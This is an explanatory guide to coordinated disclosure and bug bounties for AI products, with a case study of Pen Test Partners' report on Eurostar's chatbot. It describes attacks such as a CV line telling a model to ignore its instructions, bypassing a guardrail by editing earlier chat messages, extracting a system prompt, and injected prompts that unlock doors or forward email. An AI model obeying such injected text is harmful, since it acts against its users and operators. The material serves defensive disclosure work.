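# Handling security reports about AI products: intake, response times, bounties and disputes with researchers

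## What a security report about an AI product is and the steps it goes through

A security report is a message in which an outsider tells a company about a weakness in a product it sells or runs. An AI product may be a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent, which is a system that acts for its user, for example by sending emails or running programs. The outsider, or reporter, may be a university researcher, a security firm, or a customer who found the problem by accident. Companies have reason to want these reports because their own tests miss some weaknesses, which someone else could find and exploit.

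The usual way to handle reports is coordinated disclosure, which comes from ordinary software and is about thirty years old. The reporter tells the company first and publishes only after a fix, or after a deadline that the two have agreed or the reporter has announced. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would give attackers a method before users have a defence, and never publishing, which would leave users uninformed and the company under little pressure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such cases, reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when?

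A company that wants reports sets up a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which is a published channel for reports and a set of rules. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that also pays for valid reports. The rules define a scope, which is the products and kinds of flaw the company accepts reports on. They should also include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban researchers who follow the rules or take legal action against them. Many companies hire an intake provider to receive the reports and often to sort them. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed twelve reporting systems and then built a shared one. Of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), only 64% had a disclosure channel.

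### From discovery to payment

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text placed where it will read it as if the text were an instruction from its user or operator.

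Suppose a researcher discovers the trick before any candidate does. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives official advice on what should happen next. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in July with the National Security Agency and cybersecurity bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The agencies advise researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as they must to confirm it. In this case, the researcher would test one doctored CV of their own and not look at anyone else's file.

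Next the reporter submits the finding through a web form, an email address or an intake provider. CISA recommends that companies put a file named security.txt on their websites with contact details and the rules for reporting. If a company has no channel, or nobody answers, the reporter can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A good report has a summary, a proof of concept (the smallest demonstration that the weakness is real) and an estimate of the harm. For AI products, developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. The access route matters because a model such as Claude runs on Anthropic's own website, through a programming interface, and inside other firms' products such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the surveyed forms collected only the model's name, or left the rest to free text.

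The company's security team or its intake provider then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing this within two to three business days, and advises companies to keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal the details.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the report is valid, how severe the problem is and who must act. An intake provider often tries to reproduce the behaviour and checks it against the scope before the security team takes over. At an AI company, the problem may belong to someone outside the security team. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its older one for security, it warned reporters that the two teams might reroute reports between them. For the CV tool, triage has to determine whether the work falls to the engineers who wrote the tool, the people who train the model, or a different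 company that supplies the model.

The responsible party prepares the fix, which may be new code, a changed setting or an extra control around the product. CISA wants companies to show the fix to the reporter, who can check that it works, and to search their products for other weaknesses of the same class.

Then the company publishes an advisory describing the problem, the affected versions and the remedy, on a date agreed with the reporter. The advisory should carry a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that users and defenders can use to refer to that vulnerability. Authorised organisations assign these numbers, and a company can become one of them for its own products. CISA advises against silent (unannounced) fixes because customers who do not know about a fix are less likely to install it. Users are responsible for installing the fix, though they may have nothing to install if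 the product is a chatbot that runs on the company's servers.

The company credits the reporter in the advisory if the reporter agrees. If the report earns a bounty, the company also pays the reporter at a time set by the bounty rules, which may be well before publication.

CERT/CC advises presuming benevolence at all these steps, because a person who has taken the trouble to report a problem most likely wants to reduce the risk. Some companies instead use adversarial framing, which here means describing a good-faith reporter as an attacker, an extortionist or a liar, in private or in public.

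### Vulnerabilities and flaws

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone cross a security boundary, for example by reading another user's data or making a system act without permission. Many failures of AI products don't cross a security boundary. For example, a hiring model can mark down one group of applicants without leaking data or being attacked.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word "flaw" for the wider class and defined it as any unexpected behaviour of a model "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent and scope come from the model card, where the developer describes what the model is for and where it is known to fail. Scope here means the model's intended operation, not what a bounty covers. Under one of the paper's sample cards, the model's pictures should be safe for children and free of demographic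 bias. A gruesome picture from that model would be a flaw, and anyone could report it by submitting the input, the output and the part of the card that the output contradicts.

One bad output is often not enough for a useful report, because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Its maker can do little with a report that one junk message got through, and not much more with a thousand such messages, but a method for getting past the filter is useful. Under their proposal, the company first checks that the examples support the claim and then compares them with the model card. It may reject a report because the reporter picked an unrepresentative sample. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential company data before it rules. They wanted the panel because sometimes only the company can verify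 that the problem exists, and it should not then be the sole judge.

A problem with this definition is that a company that promises little has few flaws. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for a model from the French developer Mistral was too sparse for their process, and they suggest that widespread uses of a general-purpose model should be in scope even if the developer didn't plan for them. Longpre and colleagues tie flaws even less closely to the company's own documents, defining a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They use "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy.

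Companies have adopted part of the idea. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. OpenAI does occasionally run private bounties for certain kinds of jailbreaks.

### The layers of an AI product

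Who can fix a flaw depends on which part of the product it is in. The outermost layer, the website or app, has familiar web flaws. For example, a customer might be able to see another customer's conversations by changing a number in the page's address. Web developers know how to fix this kind of flaw, which doesn't involve the model.

The company or the user may connect the model to tools and data behind the interface, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a lock. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples from Google's list of qualifying bugs. In one, an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise a person's email and send the summary to the attacker. The same injected text would do far less damage in a chatbot with no tools. David C advises designers to assume that the worst outcome of prompt injection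 is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

Safeguards are the filters around a model and the training that teaches it to refuse. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write a phishing email is a flaw in these safeguards. The same output can count as a flaw in one product and not in another. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, the card for a bare language model lists hate speech as a possible output. A complete system adds a hate-speech detector and, according to its card, blocks hate speech, so producing it is a flaw only in the complete system.

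Other flaws lie in the model itself. In 2023 Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT emit passages memorised from its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published their findings 90 days later. Cattell and colleagues cite this as a case of the ordinary disclosure routine applied to a model. The memorised text was in the model, so there was no faulty web page to correct.

The last layer is the outside company that supplies the model. Many sellers of AI products rent or download a model that somebody else trained. Cattell and colleagues offer a sample scope statement for a language model without protections, and it puts prompt injection out of scope. If a shop builds a customer-service bot on such a model and adds no protections of its own, the bot is vulnerable to prompt injection, which the supplier has already declined to treat as a flaw. The shop usually cannot retrain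 the model itself.

### Where AI products strain the process

Coordinated disclosure developed around software that mostly behaves the same way each time and that a programmer can fix by changing the code. AI products often lack both traits, and their flaws spread across companies more easily than most software flaws do.

An AI product might not give the same response to an input twice, even with the same model and settings. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that when Google staff failed to reproduce a report, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour appeared only about once in a hundred tries. If each try is independent and succeeds 1% of the time, a tester who makes 100 attempts still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing, and needs about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. Longpre and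 Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore ask reporters to state how often the bad output appears. OpenAI's safety bounty covers injected text that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

A company often cannot patch a model the way it patches code. David C compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it completely by marking the form's contents as data, which the database will then never execute. A language model has no equivalent mark, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, without separating instructions from data. For this reason, he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and that companies should limit what a hijacked model can do. Jailbreaks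 present a similar problem, since Brown and Jaycox suspect that any given model may have an infinite number of them. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies for a flawed model as retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, all of which take more work than correcting a line of code. They add that users of a hosted model seldom see which version they are using, and that once the company changes it, outsiders no longer have the old version on which to reproduce the problem.

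The same flaw can also affect several companies' products. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, one of which worked, in almost the same words, on eight chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April, and published the notice on 25 April. DeepSeek, the only company with a statement printed in the notice, called the matter a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Its entry therefore reads "Not Affected", although CERT/CC names its chatbot among those on which the jailbreak worked.

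Like ordinary software, AI products share weaknesses wherever companies build on the same components. In November 2026, Matthews (2026) reported dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems, in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Amazon Web Services was among the companies affected. Someone who finds such a problem in one product rarely checks the others, as Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that companies pass the reports they receive on to competitors.

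## One report from start to finish: the Eurostar chatbot

In June 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners told Eurostar, which runs passenger trains through the Channel Tunnel, about four weaknesses in the chatbot on its website. The flaws were modest, and nobody has shown that they harmed a customer. Eurostar did not answer the report and later had no record of it. When the firm persisted, one of Eurostar's security executives brought up blackmail. Pen Test Partners published its findings 194 days after its first email.

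Pen Test Partners sells penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Eurostar had not hired the firm. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the work began when a researcher was planning a train trip from London. Willing (2025) reports in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that Ross Donald, head of the firm's core testing team, examined the chatbot under Eurostar's published disclosure programme.

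### What the researchers found

The chatbot used a language model to answer general enquiries. Such models usually keep no memory of a conversation, so the customer's browser sent the whole exchange back to the server with every new message. A guardrail (a filter for content the company does not allow) checked messages before they reached the model. When a message passed, the system could attach a cryptographic signature, a code showing that the filter had approved the message.

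The server verified only the newest message's signature. The older messages were in the customer's browser, where the customer could edit them, and the server passed the edited versions to the model as trusted text. A person could get any text past the filter by putting it in an older message and ending the conversation with a harmless one.

Donald then used prompt injection to extract the model's name and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any customer writes to it. Willing explains that a system prompt can help an attacker plan further attacks because it describes how the chatbot decides what to say and formats its answers.

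Those instructions told the model to write its answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that it could link to help articles. The chat window did not filter the HTML before displaying it. Donald got the model to produce only harmless examples of other HTML, but an attacker could have used the same flaw to put a phishing link or a malicious script inside what looked like an answer from Eurostar. Running a script in someone's browser this way is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Donald had found only "self-XSS", in which the script runs in the attacker's own browser.

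Each conversation and message also had an identifier, normally a long random string, but the server accepted simple made-up strings instead. Donald thought this could make the HTML problem worse. If Eurostar stored conversations and reloaded them by identifier, an attacker might plant a script in a chat that another customer's browser would later open. He did not test the idea from end to end, and his firm said it had not tried to reach other people's conversations or data.

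Most of this concerns the website around the model. Donald recommended enforcing the filter's decisions on the server, validating the identifiers, and not displaying the model's replies directly as HTML, all of which are ordinary web security measures. He also advised giving a model only the tools and data it needs. Web developers can do all of this without retraining the model, so the difficulty of repairing language models does not explain the months that followed.

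### Fifty days without a record

Donald emailed the findings to Eurostar's address for vulnerability reports on 11 June 2025, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Eurostar did not acknowledge that email or the one he sent on 18 June. CISA now suggests acknowledging reports within two to three business days, which would have given Eurostar until 16 June.

On 7 July, day 26, the firm's managing partner, Ken Munro, wrote privately to Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. According to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, a digest of a story in The Register, Munro was advised about a week later to use the vulnerability reporting programme, which his firm had done a month earlier, and on 31 July, day 50, the firm learned that Eurostar had no record of the report.

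Eurostar had changed its intake in the meantime. In February 2025, its *Responsible Disclosure* policy listed an email address for reports. By March 2026, the same page had no email address and directed reporters to a separate disclosure site. Willing writes that Eurostar outsourced the programme after Donald's first email and opened a new page with a form. Someone would have had to move Donald's report from the old mailbox to the new system, and evidently nobody did. Donald wondered "how many disclosures were lost during this process".

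The outsourcing explains the "no record" answer better than it explains the silence in June. Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email, so the message had arrived. According to Hackread, the outsourcing happened at about the time of the report. If so, perhaps nobody was still checking the old mailbox. If the change came later, staff missed two messages while the mailbox was still the official channel. The published dates do not show which happened.

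Eurostar's policy gave Donald no way to tell whether silence meant that the company was working on the report, had rejected it or had lost it. The company promised to deal "promptly" with reports that it believed met its rules, but it set no deadline for a reply. It also listed kinds of reports that it would not answer, including vague reports and those about generic weaknesses. The 2026 version of the policy has the same wording.

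### The blackmail remark

Press accounts differ on how strongly Eurostar raised the subject of blackmail in the LinkedIn exchange. City AM wrote of "blackmail accusations", and Hackread also used the word "accused". SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) is milder in its text, where a security executive suggested that Pen Test Partners' conduct "could be interpreted as blackmail" if the firm kept raising the flaws. Briefly's report identifies the speaker as the head of security and includes the word "allegedly". The milder version is probably closer to the real exchange, because it reports what the executive suggested while the others mostly characterise it, but it still comes from Pen Test Partners' side. Eurostar's statements in City AM do not mention the remark.

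Donald replied in his post that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. The known facts support him. His firm had written twice to the address Eurostar advertised and then sent a private message to the person in charge. Eurostar offers no rewards for reports, and neither City AM nor SiliconANGLE mentions a demand for money. Telling someone that their conduct could look like blackmail is milder than accusing them of it, but the recipient still has to wonder whether a lawyer's letter will follow.

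The lost email may explain part of this. If the head of security didn't know about the earlier report, Munro's message could have looked like a stranger's first approach. This is a guess, and it would not excuse the remark, since Munro could have given the date of the original email if asked.

In its written rules, Eurostar reserved the right to "deal appropriately with attack and extortion attempts" but offered no safe harbour to researchers who followed the policy. It also required reporters to keep everything they learned about its systems confidential, with no end date and no mention of publication. Read literally, this forbids reporters from ever publishing their findings, which is the last step of coordinated disclosure.

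### How serious the flaws were

Eurostar's main public defence was that no sensitive customer data was at risk. A spokesperson told City AM that the chatbot "did not have access to other systems" and that all such data is behind a customer login. The company also called the chatbot an experimental service. Donald himself wrote that prompt injection had not exposed other users' data, and Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) noted that the output of his attack could reach only him.

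Some coverage was more alarming than the evidence justified. Hackread called the flaws critical. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* said an attacker might be able to extract customer data, then explained that Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database.

A developer who works on an open-source tool for red teaming language models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses, objected that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities at all. In his view, a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm, and Donald had shown neither. He went through the findings one at a time:

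- Getting past the guardrail of a public help chatbot with no tools only lets someone steer the model with different text, which is possible with any language model.
- A system prompt is not necessarily a secret. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI publishes those for Grok.
- The unfiltered HTML was a real bug but a minor one. HackerOne's list of ineligible findings includes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts.
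- The unverified identifiers could have led to something serious, but Donald had not shown that they did.

He would have accepted a script that ran in another customer's session, for example, or a refund the chatbot issued without authority. He also thought the firm's advice on fixing the chatbot was sound.

His tool is an alternative to the manual testing that Pen Test Partners sells, so he may have an interest in the argument, but the researchers conceded much of it themselves. They wrote that the issues were not very serious, and they worried mainly about what would happen once the chatbot could handle bookings or personal accounts.

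He is right about the guardrail and the system prompt if a vulnerability has to let someone cross a security boundary. The guardrail bypass was still a flaw in the wider sense, because Eurostar presumably did not intend its filter to ignore most of the conversation. David C advises judging prompt injection by the tools an attacker can reach, which also suggests a low severity here because this model had no access to other systems.

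The objection is weaker on the identifiers. Other people who discussed the findings online doubted that an attacker could guess the random identifier of someone else's chat, and one could think of no practical abuse except using the model at Eurostar's expense. But whether there was a real danger depended on how Eurostar stored and reloaded conversations, which Donald could not see. The developer acknowledged that testing access to other users' chats would have been out of scope, and Eurostar's policy told reporters not to put customer data at risk. Donald might have tested for access between two of his own sessions. Eurostar's engineers could have settled the question by reading their code, if the report had reached them.

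### How Eurostar handled the report

The severity of the flaws has little bearing on whether Eurostar should have replied, because a company cannot know how serious a report is until somebody reads it. If the developer who criticised the findings had triaged the report for Eurostar, he might have closed two of them as harmless and sent the HTML bug to the web team. Donald would then have had an answer within days and could have disputed it. Hackaday thought that Eurostar had perhaps been spared a breach, and agreed with Donald that the company could have responded better.

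Eurostar told City AM that it had addressed the issues "promptly". That is hard to reconcile with having no record of the report on day 50, unless Eurostar counts from the day it found the email. How much Eurostar fixed is also unclear. Willing reports that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, and City AM says the flaws were gone, but Briefly says Eurostar patched some of them. Donald wrote that he did not know how Eurostar had fixed the issues or whether it had fully fixed every one. Eurostar could have removed this doubt by telling him what it had changed and asking him to retest it.

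Pen Test Partners waited to publish for more than twice the 90 days that Google's researchers gave OpenAI over ChatGPT's memorised text.

The table compares what Eurostar did with what it would have done if it had a working process. The accounts don't give exact dates for the blackmail remark or the discovery of the original email.

| Date | What Eurostar did | What a working process would have done |
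|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 (day 0): Donald emails the report | Sent no acknowledgement | Sent a reference number at once and a reply from a person by 16 June |
| 18 June (day 7): Donald follows up | Sent no reply | Found the first email, apologised for the delay and given a date for the triage decision |
| 7 July (day 26): Munro writes to the head of security on LinkedIn | Took about a week to answer | Asked when and where the firm had sent the report, and named one person to deal with it |
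| About 14 July (day 33) | Told the firm to use the disclosure programme | Treated the June email as a valid submission and searched the old mailbox |
| 31 July (day 50) | Had no record of the report | Moved all open reports before changing the intake, or at least asked for a new copy and kept the original date |
| During the LinkedIn exchange | Suggested, by the firm's account, that its persistence could look like blackmail | Asked what the firm wanted and whether it planned to publish |
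| After the "no record" answer | Found the original email and fixed at least some of the flaws | Told Donald which findings it accepted, shown him the fixes and invited him to retest |
| 22 December (day 194): Pen Test Partners publishes | Had left Donald unsure what it had fixed | Agreed the date in advance, published its own account of the fixes and credited Donald |

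## Publishing a channel, a scope and permission to test

Before the first report arrives, a company can prevent much of what went wrong at Eurostar by publishing a reporting channel that somebody reads, a scope that covers its AI products, and permission to test them.

### The channel

The easiest piece to publish is security.txt, the contact file that CISA recommends. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and a disclosure policy, and it expires on 31 December 2026. The expiry date gives the company a reason to check periodically that the links still work. OpenAI's file has no expiry date, but it lists an email address as well as the Bugcrowd page, which helps reporters who would rather not use an intake provider. It also links to a key for encrypting reports and has a digital signature, which shows that OpenAI wrote the file.

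The linked pages need the same care. When Anthropic moved reporting from its old disclosure programme to its bug bounty, it left a notice on the old page with a link to the new form and a promise to keep triaging the reports it already had. Eurostar could have given Donald the same kind of information in two sentences.

A form has to collect the details companies need for fast triage without getting so long that reporters give up. In their survey of twelve reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues counted 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Their own form has six required fields and up to thirty in all, and the answers to a few early yes-or-no questions determine which of the others appear.

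Two of the questions they discuss belong on any company's form. One is whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Companies and coordinators called this critical for deciding which reports to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google collected it. The other is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Possessing or sending such material may be a crime even for someone reporting it, so the form has to warn reporters before they attach anything and direct them to the proper authorities. Of the twelve systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had such guidance on its form, though Google sends researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

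Only three of the twelve systems accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and Appel recommend a system that lets reporters stay anonymous and still talk to the company while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only a company email address, which does not support this well.

The policy should also name the role that owns the channel, such as the head of product security, and give a second contact for reports that have had no answer. Without a second contact, reporters will do what Munro did and look for an executive on LinkedIn. The owner should have a deputy and should know about every open report, including those an intake provider is handling.

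AI companies most often go wrong with the channel for safety reports that are not security bugs. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. They think this confusion contributes to a habit of posting jailbreaks on social media.

Anthropic, for example, has published three different channels for reporting jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one email address, and its bounty policy, published in May 2026, gives another. A support page adds a form for universal jailbreaks (techniques that consistently get past the safeguards on many harmful questions) that yield information about biological threats. A person with a new jailbreak could reasonably choose any of the three.

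Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. A single form that asks whether the report concerns security or safety, with staff who redirect it if the reporter guessed wrong, would work better than just adding more addresses, which would not fix the problem.

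### What 264 AI companies publish

The most detailed evidence on these policies comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They took product lists in nine AI categories from the market research firm Gartner and merged duplicates, which left 264 companies. They then searched for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on company websites. They found policies for 168 companies. They could find no channel for the other 96, though two of those companies may have shut down.

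The researchers divided each document into standard elements, such as scope, response times and safe harbour. They then sorted 422 passages by theme, all from the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also used archived pages and change logs to see how the policies had developed.

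Of the 264 companies in the sample, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 8% offered only an address or a similar contact. Companies that provide models did much better than the rest. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Across the whole sample, just 18% of companies mentioned AI in their policies.

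Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in other ways. Of these policies, 65% committed to response times, against 31% of those that did not mention AI, and 67% offered safe harbour, against 18%. Companies with experienced security teams are likely both to mention AI and to make these commitments, so mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference. The percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, promised researchers any safe harbour.

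The policies also lagged behind research. Model extraction attacks copy a model by querying it. Academics published the first one in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies were faster with prompt injection, which the software company Asana put in scope in 2020. The earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in any policy was Tripadvisor's December 2018 statement that its AI product was out of scope.

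The next table shows how often policies explicitly put different kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of a security goal, such as reading another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial example (an input altered to make a model misread it) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
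| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false statement that the model made up) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts. The paper gives different figures elsewhere, 17% for hallucination and 42% for harmful output, but with counts this small, a single policy can account for the difference. The 71% for prompt injection covers only the 14 policies that mention it, 10 of which accept it. Most of the 264 companies in the sample did not say either way.

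Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" because these companies tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, give detailed rules and encouragement. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attacks to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to an unpaid side channel. The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies, whose policies do not mention AI. The remaining 103 are labeled "restrictive", which is a little harsh, since only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports and the others have no channel.

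Thirty-three bounty programmes accepted AI flaws and published what they would pay. Twenty offered their ordinary rates, nine offered more than they did for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary vulnerability.

The study covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do. Cursor's policy does not mention AI, but Cursor has fixed a flaw in which injected text made its coding agent run an attacker's program. Outsiders cannot see private bounty programmes, and the data end in August 2025. The sample also leaves out companies that only install a chatbot on their website, such as Eurostar. A preliminary look by the researchers suggests that smaller sellers using off-the-shelf AI components have not yet written rules for AI flaws. If so, the situation is probably worse across all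 AI products than in the sample.

### Defining the scope by effect or by attack

A company can define its scope by the security goal that a flaw violates or by the name of the attack. The usual security goals are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read data), integrity (they cannot change it) and availability (the service keeps running). OpenAI (2025) started with these goals when it explained which flaws it may assign a CVE identifier, then excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" by name.

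Defining scope by attack name causes trouble because one technique can have trivial or serious results. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections were not in scope. Yet Google's list of qualifying bugs includes an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. The two statements are consistent if Google excludes prompt injection itself but accepts reports of the damage it can do. A researcher who read only the exclusion might not report an attack like the one on Google Home.

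An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in force in March 2025, was clearer on this point. A prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or belongings. Extracting a system prompt qualified only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Donald's extraction of Eurostar's system prompt would probably not have qualified under these rules, but a script planted in another customer's chat would have had a much better chance.

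Defining scope by effect has drawbacks too. The reporter has to show the effect, which may be impossible without touching another person's data. A researcher who is new to security may not realise that "integrity" includes tricking an assistant into sending an email. The best policies therefore define scope by effect and give named attacks as examples. Most of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues rate highest describe the AI flaws they accept or give examples, and five make exceptions to their exclusions when a reporter can demonstrate harm.

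It also helps to publish decisions the company has already made. Anthropic warns bounty hunters that its coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode that edits files without asking, and that other programs may then run those files. It also tells them that it considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. Researchers may disagree, but they learn about the decision before they spend a week on a report.

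### Why companies exclude jailbreaks and harmful output

Companies give several reasons for their exclusions. In the Edinburgh study, eight companies said that such reports show too little impact, and seven said that the behaviour is expected of a language model. Five said that the results cannot be reproduced reliably, four that the risk is low, and two that there is no fix. OpenAI explained the last reason in its 2024 bounty rules, writing that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

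The paper takes its title from Google's sentence about abuse risks being "inherent to product features", which it treats as another reason for exclusion. In Google's rules, however, the sentence is about abuse of any product, AI or not. One of Google's examples is a way to post enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a business's rating. Google reasoned that it could not remove the feature and should instead protect it against mass exploitation, so it accepted such reports and paid up to $13,337 for those that helped. Jailbreaks were out of scope in the same document, but Google excluded them separately and directed them to another channel.

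Evidence from public incidents weighs against these reasons. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content safety problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage and public submissions, so it may overstate misinformation, which people notice, and understate security flaws, which companies can fix quietly. The figures also don't show that a report to the company would have prevented any of the incidents. Perhaps for that reason, the researchers recommend that companies at least track harmful output and provide a dedicated way to report it, but don't argue that all of it belongs in a bounty.

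A company probably cannot remove every jailbreak, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that it can usually block a particular one once it knows about it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute said that bounties for such bypasses could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The companies' argument is therefore a decent reason not to pay for every rude answer, but it does little to justify leaving reports of methods that work across many harmful questions unread.

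### A sample scope clause

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model, and the chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's scope clause could read as follows:

> 1. This scope covers the chat assistant on our website and in our app, including our server code, the instructions and filters we add to the model, and the assistant's access to orders and refunds.
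> 2. We accept any flaw that lets a person see or change someone else's data or chats, get a refund or discount they are not entitled to, run code on our servers or in another person's browser, or read passwords and other secrets. Prompt injections and jailbreaks count if they lead to one of these results.
> 3. We also want to hear about safety problems, such as dangerous advice, worse service for one group of customers, or false statements about customers' rights. Use the same form and tick "safety". We answer these reports but do not pay for them.
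> 4. We do not accept odd or rude answers that you asked for in your own chat, or copies of the assistant's instructions that contain no secrets. If you think one of these leads to something worse, tell us how.
> 5. [Supplier] provides the language model. Report any problem to us; you do not have to work out whether it comes from the model or from our software. If you agree, we will pass it on to [Supplier] and tell you what they say. We cannot give you permission to test [Supplier]'s own systems.
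> 6. Use only your own accounts. If you ask, we will give you two test accounts with invented orders, so that you can check whether one can reach the other's data. If you see a real customer's data, stop and tell us.

The fifth paragraph follows a recommendation by Piao and colleagues that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports or name the model and say where to report its flaws. The shop should do both. If the supplier does not accept reports of prompt injection, the shop has to limit the damage itself, for example by requiring a person to approve refunds.

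With two test accounts like these, Donald could have checked his suspicion about Eurostar's identifiers without putting anyone's data at risk.

The shop should read its contract with the supplier before publishing the clause. Researchers' test messages will reach the supplier's model through the shop's account, and the supplier might suspend that account if the messages break its rules.

### What a safe harbour can promise

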